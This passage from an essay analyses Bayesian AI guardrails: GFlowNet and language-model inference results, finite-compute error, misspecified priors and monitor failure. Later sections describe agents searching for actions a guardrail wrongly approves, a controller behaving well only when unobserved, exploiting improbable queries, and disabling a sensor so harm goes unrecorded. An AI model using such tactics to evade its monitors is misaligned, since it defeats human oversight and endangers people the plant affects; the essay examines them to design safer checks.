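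This is amortised inference, because most of the computation happens during training and the network then produces samples quickly. The saving is narrower here than in the Scientist AI plan. The network's input is the graph built so far, and the data affect the network only through the scores. New plant logs would change the scores, so the engineers would have to retrain the network.

### How close the networks came

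Listing every graph is feasible only up to about five variables. For each of 20 random networks of that size, Deleu, Góis and colleagues generated 100 data points, scored all 29,281 graphs, and compared the exact probability of each possible arrow with the GFlowNet's estimate. The exact and estimated probabilities were strongly correlated, both for arrows and for indirect causal paths.

The 2023 method, JSP-GFN, samples a graph and then its parameters, such as the strength of each effect, so it doesn't have to average over those parameters to score a graph. This avoids one form of the third difficulty. The comparison again used 20 datasets of 100 observations on five variables. The table shows the typical error in an arrow's estimated probability and the correlation between the estimated and exact probabilities.

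| Method | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 to 0.019 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG (GFlowNet for graphs, variational for numbers) | 0.237 | 0.816 |
| Refitting on resampled data, two versions | 0.263 and 0.305 | 0.635 and 0.570 |
| DiBS (variational) | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| MCMC, two versions | 0.357 | 0.067 and 0.028 |

JSP-GFN was about eleven times as accurate as its nearest rival. MCMC did so poorly on this small problem that the results probably reflect these particular samplers, which had to explore graphs and their numerical parameters together, more than MCMC in general.

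Larger tests needed indirect measures of success:

| Variables | Observations | Measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 proteins (2022) | 5,400, including interventions | Reference graph, where 0.5 is guessing | GFlowNet 0.700, MCMC 0.665, exact posterior 0.816 |
| 20, simulated (2023) | 100 | New data | Better than all rivals on linear models, competitive on others |
| 50, simulated (2022) | 100 | True graph and new data | Competitive, but more variable |
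| 61 genes (2023) | 2,628 | New data | Prediction loss of 265,000, against 1.07 million and 4.88 million for MCMC |

The protein test in the first row is the most informative, because other researchers had found a way to calculate exact arrow probabilities for 11 variables without listing every graph. The GFlowNet came closer than MCMC to the exact posterior but was still far from it. At 50 variables, the network fitted its training objective less well. On the 61 genes, JSP-GFN predicted new data much better than MCMC. This doesn't show that the network covered the whole posterior, because a few good graphs can be enough to produce good predictions.

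Another check doesn't require the exact posterior. If the network matches the posterior, plotting the logarithm of its probability for each sample against the logarithm of the sample's score should give a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was close to 1 on the non-linear problem with 20 variables. But the samples came from the network itself, so the check can't reveal graphs the network never produces. Deleu and colleagues therefore claim accuracy "at least around the modes it captures", where a mode is a region of high-scoring graphs.

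The same check exposed a problem with larger datasets. On 100 protein measurements the slope was close to 1, but on all 4,200 it was not, and the network underestimated the probability of its samples. More data make the scores vary more sharply from one graph to the next, and Deleu and colleagues had already found in 2022 that this makes the network harder to train. Shrinking the differences between scores would make training easier, but the network would then learn a different distribution.

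### From arrows to sentences

The Scientist AI plan needs explanations in language, and a sentence can also be built in steps, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, used a GFlowNet objective to train a language model to sample the hidden text between a question and its answer. Let $X$ be "The valve was open", $Y$ be "The pressure fell" and $Z$ be a sentence that connects them. The target is

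$$p(Z \mid X, Y) = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(XZY)}{\sum_{Z'} p_{\text{LM}}(XZ'Y)}$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability that the original language model gives to the whole text. The model can score any given $Z$, but the denominator runs over every possible piece of text. The GFlowNet uses $p_{\text{LM}}(XZY)$ as the score, each token as an action, and a copy of the language model as its starting point.

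In the cleanest test, the target distribution was known exactly. Hu and colleagues asked a six-billion-parameter model for random whole numbers between 0 and 100, all equally likely. The model strongly favoured some numbers, and its divergence from the target was 3.37. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to give valid numbers but left it strongly biased, since every valid number earned the same reward.

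The harder tests measured task accuracy. In one, the model learned to add and subtract with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the intermediate steps. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers, none with more than four numbers.

| Correct answers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
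| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Maximising reward | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

In another test, the model classified sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion. GFlowNet training helped most when labelled examples were scarce. With ten examples, it reached 71.4% accuracy, against 64.3% for ordinary training on the labels. With 50, ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%.

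Neither task shows how close the samples were to the posterior. The target comes from the language model's probabilities, so if the model gives the story T2 too low a probability, even perfect sampling will reproduce that mistake. Hu and colleagues say their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge. They tested models of up to six billion parameters and left open how to explore more complicated explanations.

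### Language models that propose theories

A less demanding approach is to have a language model guess theories and let the data decide between them. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, describes a problem to a language model in ordinary words and has it write many statistical models as programs. Each program $m_n$ gets a weight in proportion to the probability it gives to the data $x$:

$$w_n = \frac{P(x \mid m_n)}{\sum_{k} P(x \mid m_k)}$$

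There is no separate factor for the prior because a program's prior is the probability that the language model writes it, so more likely programs already turn up more often. Omitting the factor also avoids calculating the prior, which is usually impossible if the model reasons in words before writing its program.

In one example, the task was to forecast whether it would rain the next day, given a record of the previous 22 days. It had rained on eight of them, but wet days came in runs, and the last three were wet. The language model wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 worked. An unweighted average of their forecasts gave a 57% chance of rain. Weighting the programs by likelihood raised this to 79%, with most of the weight on one program that took several previous days into account.

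That kind of concentration was common. In a problem about opinion polls, one program out of 568 received essentially all the weight. In the hardest problem, which concerned the density of gold along a rod, the model wrote 16,384 programs, and only 71 of them worked on the larger dataset. One of those 71 again received almost all the weight, so the result was very close to a single fitted model. Since one program outweighed the other 70 combined, a 72nd might have outweighed it in turn. The concentration may therefore reflect how few good programs were drawn as much as the strength of the evidence.

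The weights are also approximate, because Domke replaces each program's likelihood with a lower bound that is easier to calculate. An error of 2.3 in the natural logarithm of that bound changes a program's weight tenfold. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) objects that the result can depend on how a model is expressed, which an exact posterior should not.

Language models also write the same theory in many ways. If a model writes T1 in nine different forms and T2 in one, all equally often, T1 starts with a nine-to-one advantage. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* treats this as a question of whether the language model's prior is good, since the weighting is correct whatever that prior is. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* merges programs that always give the same outputs and adds up their weights.

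Other systems keep a pool of theories and revise it as they go. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with sequential Monte Carlo. The language model rewrites scientific simulators, some of them hundreds of lines long, and the system selects which versions to keep using an estimated likelihood. In one test, the researchers removed the mechanism for the hormone aldosterone from a kidney simulator. Using data from only four diet combinations, each measured at five times, the system repeatedly found mechanisms close to the missing one. In another test, it extended a model of nerve cells to fit ten real recordings, producing 1,445 candidate models across ten runs.

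On all three main tasks, a version that revised a single model at a time found better-fitting models than the version that kept a population, with a loss of 243 against 256 on the nerve cells and 37 against 43 on the kidney. Wahl and colleagues describe the performance as comparable and argue that the population's advantage is its weights, which show which mechanisms remain plausible.

It is unclear how far those weights can be trusted. The proof that they approach the posterior assumes exact likelihoods and new models drawn from the prior, and the practical system has neither. It also carries some models unchanged into the next round and weights them by the same data again. If one model fits the data ten times as well as another, copying models in proportion to their weights and then weighting them again can turn a tenfold advantage into a hundredfold one. To test the weighting on its own,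 the researchers used 20 candidate models and replaced the language model with random choice. The correct model came to dominate the population, which shows that the weighting can identify the correct model when it is among the candidates, but not that it gives the others their proper weights.

Related systems depart from an exact posterior in other ways. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) weights programs that predict another agent's actions and uses only the few most probable ones. *Language and Experience* (2025) infers the rules of a game from play and from people's advice, using a language model to estimate how likely the advice would be under each set of rules. Such approximations are common in research on human thinking, where the aim is to capture how advice shifts beliefs rather than recover exact probabilities. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language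 and Code* (2026) shows the language model all its earlier hypotheses before it proposes new ones. This may produce better hypotheses, but it differs from standard sequential Monte Carlo, so the standard proofs don't automatically apply.

All these systems depend on the language model to suggest the right theory. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) asks the model for new programs whenever too few survive, and finds that the quality of these programs depends strongly on whether the model makes reliable proposals for similar data. Wahl and colleagues also name the language model's proposals as a bottleneck.

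## What does finite compute do to the safety case?

Any approximation of the exact posterior leaves a gap between the probabilities a system outputs and the ones Bayes' rule would give. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power narrows this gap, because the training objective has its minimum at the correct probabilities. But a plant that installs a guardrail gets one network after a finite amount of training, and its engineers can't use this argument to work out how wrong that network is.

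### What convergence promises

A network that imitates human answers is limited by the supply of those answers, but the inference machine in the 2025 design trains on cases generated from its own world-model, and engineers can generate as many as their budget allows. Bengio and colleagues conclude that with a larger network "we will always get improvements in performance".

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues notes that the error rate need not fall steadily as data or computation increases, even if it eventually converges. Next year's larger Predictor could therefore be worse than this year's at predicting whether a pipe will burst.

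Convergence also doesn't determine how fast the error shrinks. Suppose one network's error after $t$ units of computation is $1/t$ and another's is $1/\ln t$. Both errors go to zero, so both networks have the same asymptotic guarantee. But the first reaches an error of 0.01 after 100 units, and the second after about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ units.

The 2025 paper calls this kind of doubt computational uncertainty. More computation would reduce it, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The theories, the prior and the plant logs together determine the posterior probability of a burst pipe, but the network can still get that probability wrong. The 2026 paper leaves measuring the size of such errors to future work.

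One requirement in the 2026 design would help at finite compute. Training must give at least a fixed share $\tau_s$ of its weight to safety-relevant queries. If the loss $J$ were the average squared gap between the Predictor and the posterior, the typical (root-mean-square) error on those queries could be at most

$$\sqrt{J / \tau_s}$$

With a loss of 0.00001 and a share of one in 10,000, that limit is about 0.32, which is useless for a guardrail. With a share of one in ten, it is 0.01. The limit applies only to the average over the safety queries used in training, and nobody can measure the actual gap because the posterior can't be computed. Still, the calculation gives a good reason to devote much of the training budget to questions about harm.

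### A theory the samples miss

Suppose that one theory, with a posterior weight of 0.001, predicts that the controller's plan will certainly cause a catastrophe, and that every other theory predicts no harm. A guardrail that draws 100 theories independently from the exact posterior includes the alarming one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.095$$

In the other nine cases out of ten, it reports no danger. A 95% chance of drawing the theory at least once requires about 3,000 draws, and in general about $3/p$ draws for a theory of small weight $p$.

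How much this matters depends on the decision rule. The exact average harm probability is 0.001, so an averaging guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would permit the plan even if it computed the average exactly. For a catastrophe the limit might be 0.0005, so the guardrail should reject the plan. An estimate from 100 draws is either zero or at least 0.01, ten times the exact value, so it would lead to the right decision only by luck. Estimating the average to within about 10% takes around 100,000 draws.

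The worst-plausible rule needs the alarming theory to appear in only one draw, but its safety proof covers theories of much lower weight. When the true theory took 20 bits to describe, the proof required a cut-off of about $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$. It takes more than 60 million draws to have a 95% chance of finding a theory whose weight is just above that cut-off.

These figures also hold only for a perfect sampler. If a trained network produces the alarming theory at a tenth of the correct rate, the probability that 3,000 draws include it is 0.26. If the network never produces it, drawing more samples does not help.

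Bengio and colleagues compare training such a network to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. The explorer can guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but can rule out another mountain only by visiting every point on the map. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed and scoring each by its prior and likelihood, like any other candidate. The plant's engineers could also add every failure on their hazard lists, so that the guardrail would at least not miss a danger somebody had already written down.

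### Searching for the alarming theory

A guardrail can search for rare theories rather than rely on chance to find them. It can sample each theory with probability proportional to its posterior weight times the probability of harm under that theory. The 2024 oracle paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the same product to select a cautious theory.

Suppose instead that the alarming theory gives a harm probability of 0.9 and each of the others gives 0.001. The alarming theory's product is 0.0009, and the others' products add up to about 0.001. The alarming theory therefore accounts for about 47% of the draws, and five draws include it with probability 0.96. Under the ordinary posterior, that took about 3,000 draws.

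Saving draws requires more computation elsewhere. The target depends on the proposed action, so the engineers must either train a network that takes the action as an input or run a new search for each action. Scoring a theory also requires working out what it predicts for that action, which may take a simulation that needs a lot of compute. Bengio and colleagues note that GFlowNets can serve as approximate optimisers if engineers sharpen the target, which concentrates the draws on the highest scores. But a sharper target is harder to learn, as the experiments with larger datasets showed.

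The guardrail also doesn't need exact posterior weights to decide whether an alarming theory counts as plausible. It can compare the theory's score with the highest score found so far. If the ratio is below the cut-off, so is the theory's posterior weight, because no theory has a weight above one. Otherwise the guardrail can keep the theory as a precaution.

A search gives a lower bound on the worst plausible harm, but the safety proof needs an upper bound. If the search finds a plausible theory with a harm probability of 0.6, that is a good reason for the guardrail to reject the action. If it finds nothing alarming, either no such theory exists or the search was too short. Finite compute therefore makes approvals much less trustworthy than rejections, which matters because a mistaken approval can lead to harm, such as a burst pipe.

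### Theories that cost too much to use

A system can also find the right theory but score it too low. A theory's likelihood is a sum over all the conditions it leaves unstated, and the inference machine in the 2025 design has to estimate that sum. Bengio and colleagues observe that detailed theories often give high probability to only a few combinations of events, and finding them takes a lot of computation. A poor approximation misses these combinations and underestimates the likelihood.

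Bengio and colleagues use quantum physics as an example. Its equations are short and can be used to simulate small systems, but predicting the behaviour of a large molecule from them takes more computation than anyone has. A system with limited compute would therefore prefer chemical theories for large molecules, and biological ones for larger systems still. These theories are less general and less exact, but they give usable predictions. Bengio and colleagues accept this and conclude that the choice of theory should depend on the context.

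The bias can be much larger than the error that causes it. Suppose a detailed simulation of the plant and a simple rule of thumb deserve equal weight after 1,000 log entries. The inference machine handles the simple rule exactly, but underestimates the probability that the simulation gives each entry by 1%. The simulation's likelihood then comes out too low by a factor of

$$0.99^{-1000} \approx 23{,}000$$

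and its reported weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.00004. Another 1,000 entries would square the factor. If the errors keep pointing the same way, collecting more data without spending more computation on each entry makes the posterior worse.

This does no harm where the two theories agree about the proposed action. It hides a risk when the action falls outside the range in which anyone has checked the faster theory, or when the danger lies in a detail that theory omits. For example, the rule of thumb may describe the coolant well at normal temperatures, but only the simulation may include the reaction that makes the coolant decompose when the plant runs hotter. The guardrail then gives almost no weight to the one theory that would have led it to block the action. Engineers could protect against this by keeping slower theories on the list despite their low estimated weights and running them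 on the proposed action alone. There may be enough compute to run the simulation once even when there isn't enough to score it against years of logs.

Bengio and colleagues also see a safety advantage in favouring theories that are short and need little computation. A theory that contains a hidden agent with its own plans gets less weight, because it takes more bits to state and because working out those plans uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. But a guardrail sometimes has to evaluate a theory of this kind about the system it is checking. For example, a controller may behave well only until the engineers go home. Predicting what it does next means working out its plan, so the same preference would lower the weight of the correct theory of that controller.

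### Margins, extra time and abstention

Bengio and colleagues' main answer to these problems is to measure the likely error and lower the guardrail's limit to allow for it. In Appendix C.2 of their 2026 paper, they add that in safety-critical uses the system should abstain when uncertainty is large.

This makes an inaccurate guardrail restrictive. Suppose a plant's controller will take 1,000 actions and the total acceptable risk is 0.05. The limit for each action is then 0.00005. If the network's estimates can be wrong by 0.02, no estimate can be low enough to pass, so the guardrail rejects every action. For a controller that takes this many actions, a useful guardrail needs errors well below 0.00005 on the actions that matter.

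Engineers also have to estimate how large the errors are. The 2025 paper points to existing methods for estimating a trained network's errors, such as conformal prediction. In its usual form, engineers take held-out cases with known answers, record the network's error on each, and choose a margin wide enough to cover, say, 95% of the errors. Here the known answers would have to be exact posterior probabilities, which engineers can compute only for small problems. The 95% also holds only on average over cases like the held-out ones, and a new plan from a capable agent may not be like them.

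The 2026 paper suggests another source of error bars. "The posterior probability of a burst pipe is below 0.05" is a mathematical statement, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true. The Predictor can give this statement a probability like any other. A probability of 0.99 would support approving the action, while 0.6 would mean that the network hasn't done enough computation to determine whether the statement is true. This is an elegant way to express computational uncertainty, but the same network estimates both the risk of a burst pipe and the probability that this statement about the risk is true, so a blind spot about the pipe could affect both. The paper lists a separate estimator of the Predictor's error on deployment risk as future work.

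Using more computation when a question is asked can also help, through the slower method of averaging over explanations. Bengio and colleagues compare the network's immediate answer to human intuition, which is fast but open to bias and manipulation. Averaging over more explanations reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't correct an error that the network makes under every explanation it considers.

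### When an agent searches for the errors

So far we have taken the actions as given. In practice, an agent chooses them and keeps those that the guardrail allows.

Suppose an agent has many plans for raising the plant's output, each with a true harm probability of 0.6. The guardrail's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. A plan passes if its estimated harm probability is below 0.05, which requires an underestimate of about 3.35 on that scale. This happens for roughly one plan in 2,500, so among a million such plans, about 400 pass, and the lowest estimate is typically around 0.01.

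The agent can get a dangerous plan past the guardrail without wanting to deceive anyone. If it looks for the most productive plan that passes, and running the plant dangerously hot is productive, its search leads to plans whose danger the guardrail has underestimated. The guardrail's average error rate is then a poor guide to whether it has misjudged the plan the agent finally picks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once somebody optimises against it. Another example is the language models that exploited mistakes shared by a whole ensemble of reward models.

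The 2025 paper describes a related failure in planning. When a system plans with a single fitted model, its search can find "false treasures", rewards that exist only in the model. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by also considering the other plausible theories. That should work against errors caused by too little data. It won't remove false treasures caused by a badly computed posterior, because the network's uncertainty about the theories doesn't include its own errors in computing that posterior.

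A more accurate guardrail can hold up against even a very long search if large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies. Halving the standard deviation in the example lets through only about one dangerous plan in 100 billion. This is the strongest argument for giving the guardrail more compute, but the assumption about errors may not hold, because neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers across whole classes of unfamiliar input.

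Repeated attempts also make the guardrail less reliable. With 3,000 fresh draws per check, it catches the theory of weight 0.001 about 95% of the time. If the agent can submit ten variations of the same dangerous plan, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Storing every alarming theory found in earlier checks would fix much of this problem, but the surrounding software would have to do it because the Predictor in the 2026 design has no memory between queries.

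Bengio and colleagues identify a loophole that an agent could exploit by looking for contrived situations with almost no chance of occurring. The conditional probability of harm in such a situation is a ratio of two tiny numbers, so a tiny error can change it greatly. Suppose the situation has probability $10^{-9}$, and the situation together with harm has probability $6 \times 10^{-10}$. The harm probability is 0.6, but an error of $6 \times 10^{-10}$ in the second number can reduce it to zero. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting any query whose premise falls below a small probability threshold, especially if harm could result. But a simple threshold would also reject ordinary questions, because adding detail to a description lowers its probability. A description of a normal day that lists 40 independent readings, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-12}$.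 The test would have to compare a situation with others described in similar detail.

Another proposal is to repair loopholes as they appear. The guardrail would generate explanations and artificial cases around a suspicious query, chosen to reduce the uncertainty the attacker is exploiting, and use them to revise its estimate before answering. This is similar to how developers already train networks on attacks in advance, except that it would happen during use. It depends on the guardrail detecting that the query is suspicious.

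### What the 2026 theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and the bound holds at every stage of training. The theorem was meant to address the worry that a Predictor might acquire goals of its own. The paper explicitly excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute". It also leaves out adversarial queries and corrections to the accuracy claims for finite data and compute.

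So neither of the paper's two arguments covers an honest mistake at finite compute, such as a half-trained Predictor underestimating the risk of a burst pipe. The accuracy argument covers honest mistakes only in the limit of unlimited training, and the safety theorem, which does apply to networks with limited training, doesn't cover honest mistakes.

One reply in the paper is that approximation errors don't create a reward for steering the world, so they call for caution but don't bring back the danger of hidden goals. That is fair for the Predictor's own goals, but when the Predictor serves as a guardrail, the agent can seek out actions that the Predictor wrongly approves. The paper's estimate for its mental-health chatbot, a one in $10^{20000}$ chance of 10,000 wrong approvals, assumes that the errors are independent.

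That calculation assumes one dangerous reply at each turn. Suppose the chatbot can try 1,000 different dangerous replies at each turn, and the guardrail wrongly approves each with an independent probability of 0.01. The chance that at least one passes is then 99.996% in a single turn, and the chance that this happens in every one of 10,000 turns is about 65%. The errors are still scattered and accidental, as before. A limit on retries would help, unless the chatbot has learned to predict which replies will pass.

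Engineers also cannot calculate the theorem's bound for a real system because, according to the paper, neither of its two factors can be computed directly in practice. They could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. If they found many, they would refute the claim that such Predictors are rare, though they could not prove it by finding none.

### Does the guardrail have to match the agent?

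If an agent models chemistry better than its guardrail does, it can propose a procedure whose danger the guardrail can't predict. This suggests a guardrail must be about as capable as the agent, and so about as expensive to build. It also has to run every time the agent acts. A company under competitive pressure might decide it can't afford the guardrail.

Part of the answer is that the guardrail's job is easier than the agent's, because the agent has to find a plan while the guardrail only has to answer one question about it. This helps when the danger is easy to recognise once pointed out, but much less when the harm emerges from many harmless-looking steps.

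Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on amortisation, which means each answer takes little compute after training, and on synthetic data. With synthetic data, they can train the network on dangerous situations that are rare in real records, as developers of self-driving cars already do. In the board game Go, programs became better than any human by playing games generated from the rules, whereas imitation would have kept them near the level of the best human players.

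Unlike the rules of Go, however, a plant's world-model is inexact. If it never generates a pump fault, the synthetic data won't contain one, however much the engineers produce. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn its world-model. It also reports no known attempt, at the time of writing, to use the necessary inference methods at the scale of the largest AI systems.

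Amortisation also helps more with quick answers than with careful ones. Suppose each draw in the slower method takes one pass through the network to judge a latent statement and another to answer the query. The guardrail compares acting with abstaining and needs both passes for each, so 100 draws take 400 passes, not counting the work of proposing the statements. A language model of the same size makes about one pass per token, so the check takes roughly as much compute as writing a 400-token command. An agent's owner might accept that overhead. But catching a theory of weight 0.001 needs 3,000 draws, which take 12,000 passes, or about thirty times the compute needed to write the command.

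If a type of action could cause a catastrophe, the slow check should always run, whatever the quick estimate is. Engineers could save money by running the slow check only when the quick one is uncertain, but then a confident mistake by the quick check would never reach the slow one.

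## What if no candidate explanation is right, or a plausible one misleads?

With unlimited computing power, the plant's engineers could calculate the exact posterior for every question, and an agent would find no approximation errors to exploit. The guardrail could still approve a plan that bursts a pipe, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed theories, starting from whatever weights the prior gives them.

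### Near-certainty about a false theory

Suppose the valve lowers the pressure only while the coolant is cool, and nobody has thought of this. The coolant is cool in two thirds of the trials on the test rig. After the valve opens, the pressure falls with probability 0.9 in those trials and 0.3 in the others, or 0.7 overall. The system's list contains only T1, which always predicts 0.9, and T2, which always predicts 0.3. No theory on the list is correct, which statisticians call misspecification.

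As trials accumulate, the posterior moves towards the theory with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which is the average amount by which each trial would raise the log-odds of the true theory over the false one. It is about 0.15 for T1 and 0.34 for T2, so T1 wins. After 100 trials with 70 falls, the odds on T1 are

$$9 \times 3^{70} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^{30} \approx 10^9$$

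The controller again proposes to open the valve and run the plant hotter. The valve does nothing once the coolant is hot, so the real probability of a burst pipe is 0.6. Under T1, that probability is 0.01, and T1 has practically all the weight, so the averaging guardrail reports 0.01. The worst-plausible guardrail also reports 0.01, because T2's weight has dropped to one in a billion, below even the tiny cut-off of $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$. The proof behind that cut-off doesn't apply here because it assumed that the true theory was on the list.

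Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 oracle paper that their convergence result for independent observations can be adapted to this case by replacing the true theory with the closest ones. This doesn't help the engineers much, because closeness here is relative entropy, which measures how well a theory fits the observations they collected. T1 is the closest theory on the rig but is badly wrong about a hot plant.

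With a long list of theories, the posterior may not find the closest one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted ordinary regression models to simulated data. Every candidate assumed the same amount of noise at each point, but about half of the points had no noise at all. Although the best model on the list was a simple one, the posterior moved towards worse and more complicated models as the data grew. This happened because an average of bad models can predict much better than any of its members, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the members when their average predicts well.

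Theories that are equally wrong cause a different problem. Suppose the pressure falls half the time, one theory says 0.4, the other says 0.6, and they start with equal weights. The data favour neither in the long run, so one might expect the posterior to stay near one half. It doesn't:

| Trials | Chance that one of the two false theories has more than 99% of the weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
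| 10,000 | 91% |

Chance decides which theory wins, so two plants that each ran 10,000 trials would often end up almost certain of opposite conclusions. In *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, Yang and Zhu (2018) proved that Bayesian model selection behaves this way in general. They suspect this is why biologists get implausibly high probabilities for particular evolutionary trees from large genetic datasets. If one model is slightly less wrong than the other, it eventually wins, but the posterior can become overconfident long before it becomes reliable.

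### Repairs for an incomplete list

The simplest safeguard is to check whether the winning theory fits the data at all. T1 predicts about 90 falls in 100 trials, and the chance of 70 or fewer is below one in ten million. Bayes' rule still ranks T1 first because T2 fits even worse, but an engineer would see at once that something is missing. The check doesn't show what is missing, and if the coolant had been cool in every trial, an engineer would have seen no problem, because T1 would have fitted perfectly.

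Tempering weakens the influence of the data by raising each likelihood to a power $\eta$ below one:

$$P_\eta(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the 100 rig trials leave T2 with a weight of 1.7%, enough to block the action under a 1% cut-off. But 1,000 trials in the same proportions would reduce that weight to one in a billion again. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore choose $\eta$ from the data, lowering it when the average starts to predict much better than the individual theories. This worked well in their simulations, but it slows learning and can't add a theory to the list.

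Stacking gives up on the idea that the weights are probabilities of being true. It picks whatever weights make the averaged forecast most accurate on held-out data. On the rig, the best forecast is 0.7, which takes a weight of two thirds on T1 and one third on T2. The average harm probability is then

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.01 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 \approx 0.21$$

and the guardrail rejects the action. This is a real improvement on 0.01, achieved without anyone thinking of the coolant. It is still only about a third of the true figure, because the weights reflect how often the coolant was cool on the rig, and the controller plans to make it hot.

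Some statisticians use a set of priors and accept a decision only if it holds up under all of them. With only the plant logs as evidence, an engineer who let the prior odds between T1 and T2 range from 9:1 to 1:9 would get average harm probabilities from 0.07 to 0.54, and would leave the valve alone. This method protects against a badly chosen prior but does little about a missing theory, because 100 rig trials would make T1 the favourite even for someone who started at a million to one against it.

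In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. An example is "The pressure falls with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, which may change from trial to trial." This is true of the valve, even though it leaves out coolant. The truth only has to fall inside one of the sets, so the agent can leave out whatever it can't model. It is difficult to choose sets wide enough to contain the truth but narrow enough to permit any action. Nobody has built a large system on this theory.

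Even a list that includes programs of any length, as in the 2026 design, raises a subtler worry, because the system is part of the world and a complete theory would have to contain the computer running it. Cohen answers in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that a system imitating a person only has to be bigger than its model of that person, and that a system modelling the world can leave itself out. As long as nothing breaks the walls of the computer, "the world outside the computer, given that the walls hold" predicts exactly the same observations as the full theory, so it has an equal claim to being true. That seems right for an isolated machine, but a guardrail whose verdicts change what the plant does next must also treat its own outputs as interventions, as the 2026 design does.

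### Priors that no data can correct

Theories with shorter descriptions get more weight, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. When experiments can separate the theories, a bad choice of language delays finding the true one. Suppose T2 is true, but the language adds 100 bits to its description relative to T1's. This lowers T2's starting odds against T1 by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Each rig trial adds 1.03 to the natural logarithm of those odds, so T2 makes up the difference in $100 \times \ln 2 / 1.03$, or about 67 trials.

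If no experiment can separate two theories, whichever started out more probable stays more probable. Some of these ties are harmless. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the example of an object's mass in kilograms and its mass in pounds. Their formalism can't determine whether the first causes the second or the reverse, but it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on the answer. A tie between "safe" and "safe until the plant runs hot" does matter, because the decision to let the plant run hot depends on which is true.

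The 2026 design calls for a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favours short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms that can carry out a difficult harmful plan to occupy a small part of the space of theories, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. But a prior that favours short descriptions can give a handful of short theories more weight than an enormous number of long ones, so the rarity of these harmful mechanisms doesn't determine how much weight they get.

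Someone could also choose the data to mislead. If a contractor wants the valve opened, he can submit only the trials from cool days. Every record would be true, but the posterior would settle on T1. The 2026 paper requires that nobody curate the data adversarially, so its analysis doesn't cover this kind of attack. Recording how each dataset was put together would help, since the system could then weigh the possibility that someone had left trials out.

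### Harm that happened and harm that somebody recorded

A guardrail has to learn the meaning of "harm" from recorded data. Suppose the plant has a sensor that logs burst pipes. Under theory O, "harm" means that a pipe has burst, while under theory R it means that the log shows a burst. As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same entries, so the records don't change their relative odds. Bengio and colleagues analyse this case in the oracle paper and warn that we should not expect O to win out over R, even if every record is accurate.

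The tie matters when an agent proposes a plan that would burst a pipe and also disable the sensor, because O predicts harm and R doesn't. If the plan goes ahead, the log stays blank and counts as evidence against O, even though O was right about the harm. Suppose O had given a logged burst a probability of 0.99, and R had given a blank log the same probability. The blank log then cuts the odds on O by a factor of 99. If the two theories started with equal weights, O falls to 1%, and a second undetected burst takes it to about 0.01%.

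The oracle paper proposes acting before the first deception. With a low enough cut-off, the set of plausible theories very probably contains both O and R for as long as the records have never failed. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harmful under O, the worst-plausible rule blocks the first attempt, and therefore every attempt. An average that starts with little weight on O might instead let the first attempt through. The paper's approach depends on O being on the list with a reasonable prior, and on no sensor having failed unnoticed before the guardrail was installed.

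Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a more general version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system operates a vault that holds a diamond, and a predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The predictor could represent the theft internally and still correctly forecast that the video will show the diamond in place. To find out what the predictor has learned, the owners train a second component, the reporter, to read its internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

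People can only train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer those cases correctly. One translates what the predictor has represented, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. They agree whenever people are right, so more examples of that sort can't distinguish them. They give different answers when the camera has fooled everyone. The second may be easier to learn if the predictor already contains a good model of people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu go through a series of training strategies and describe how each might still produce the wrong reporter.

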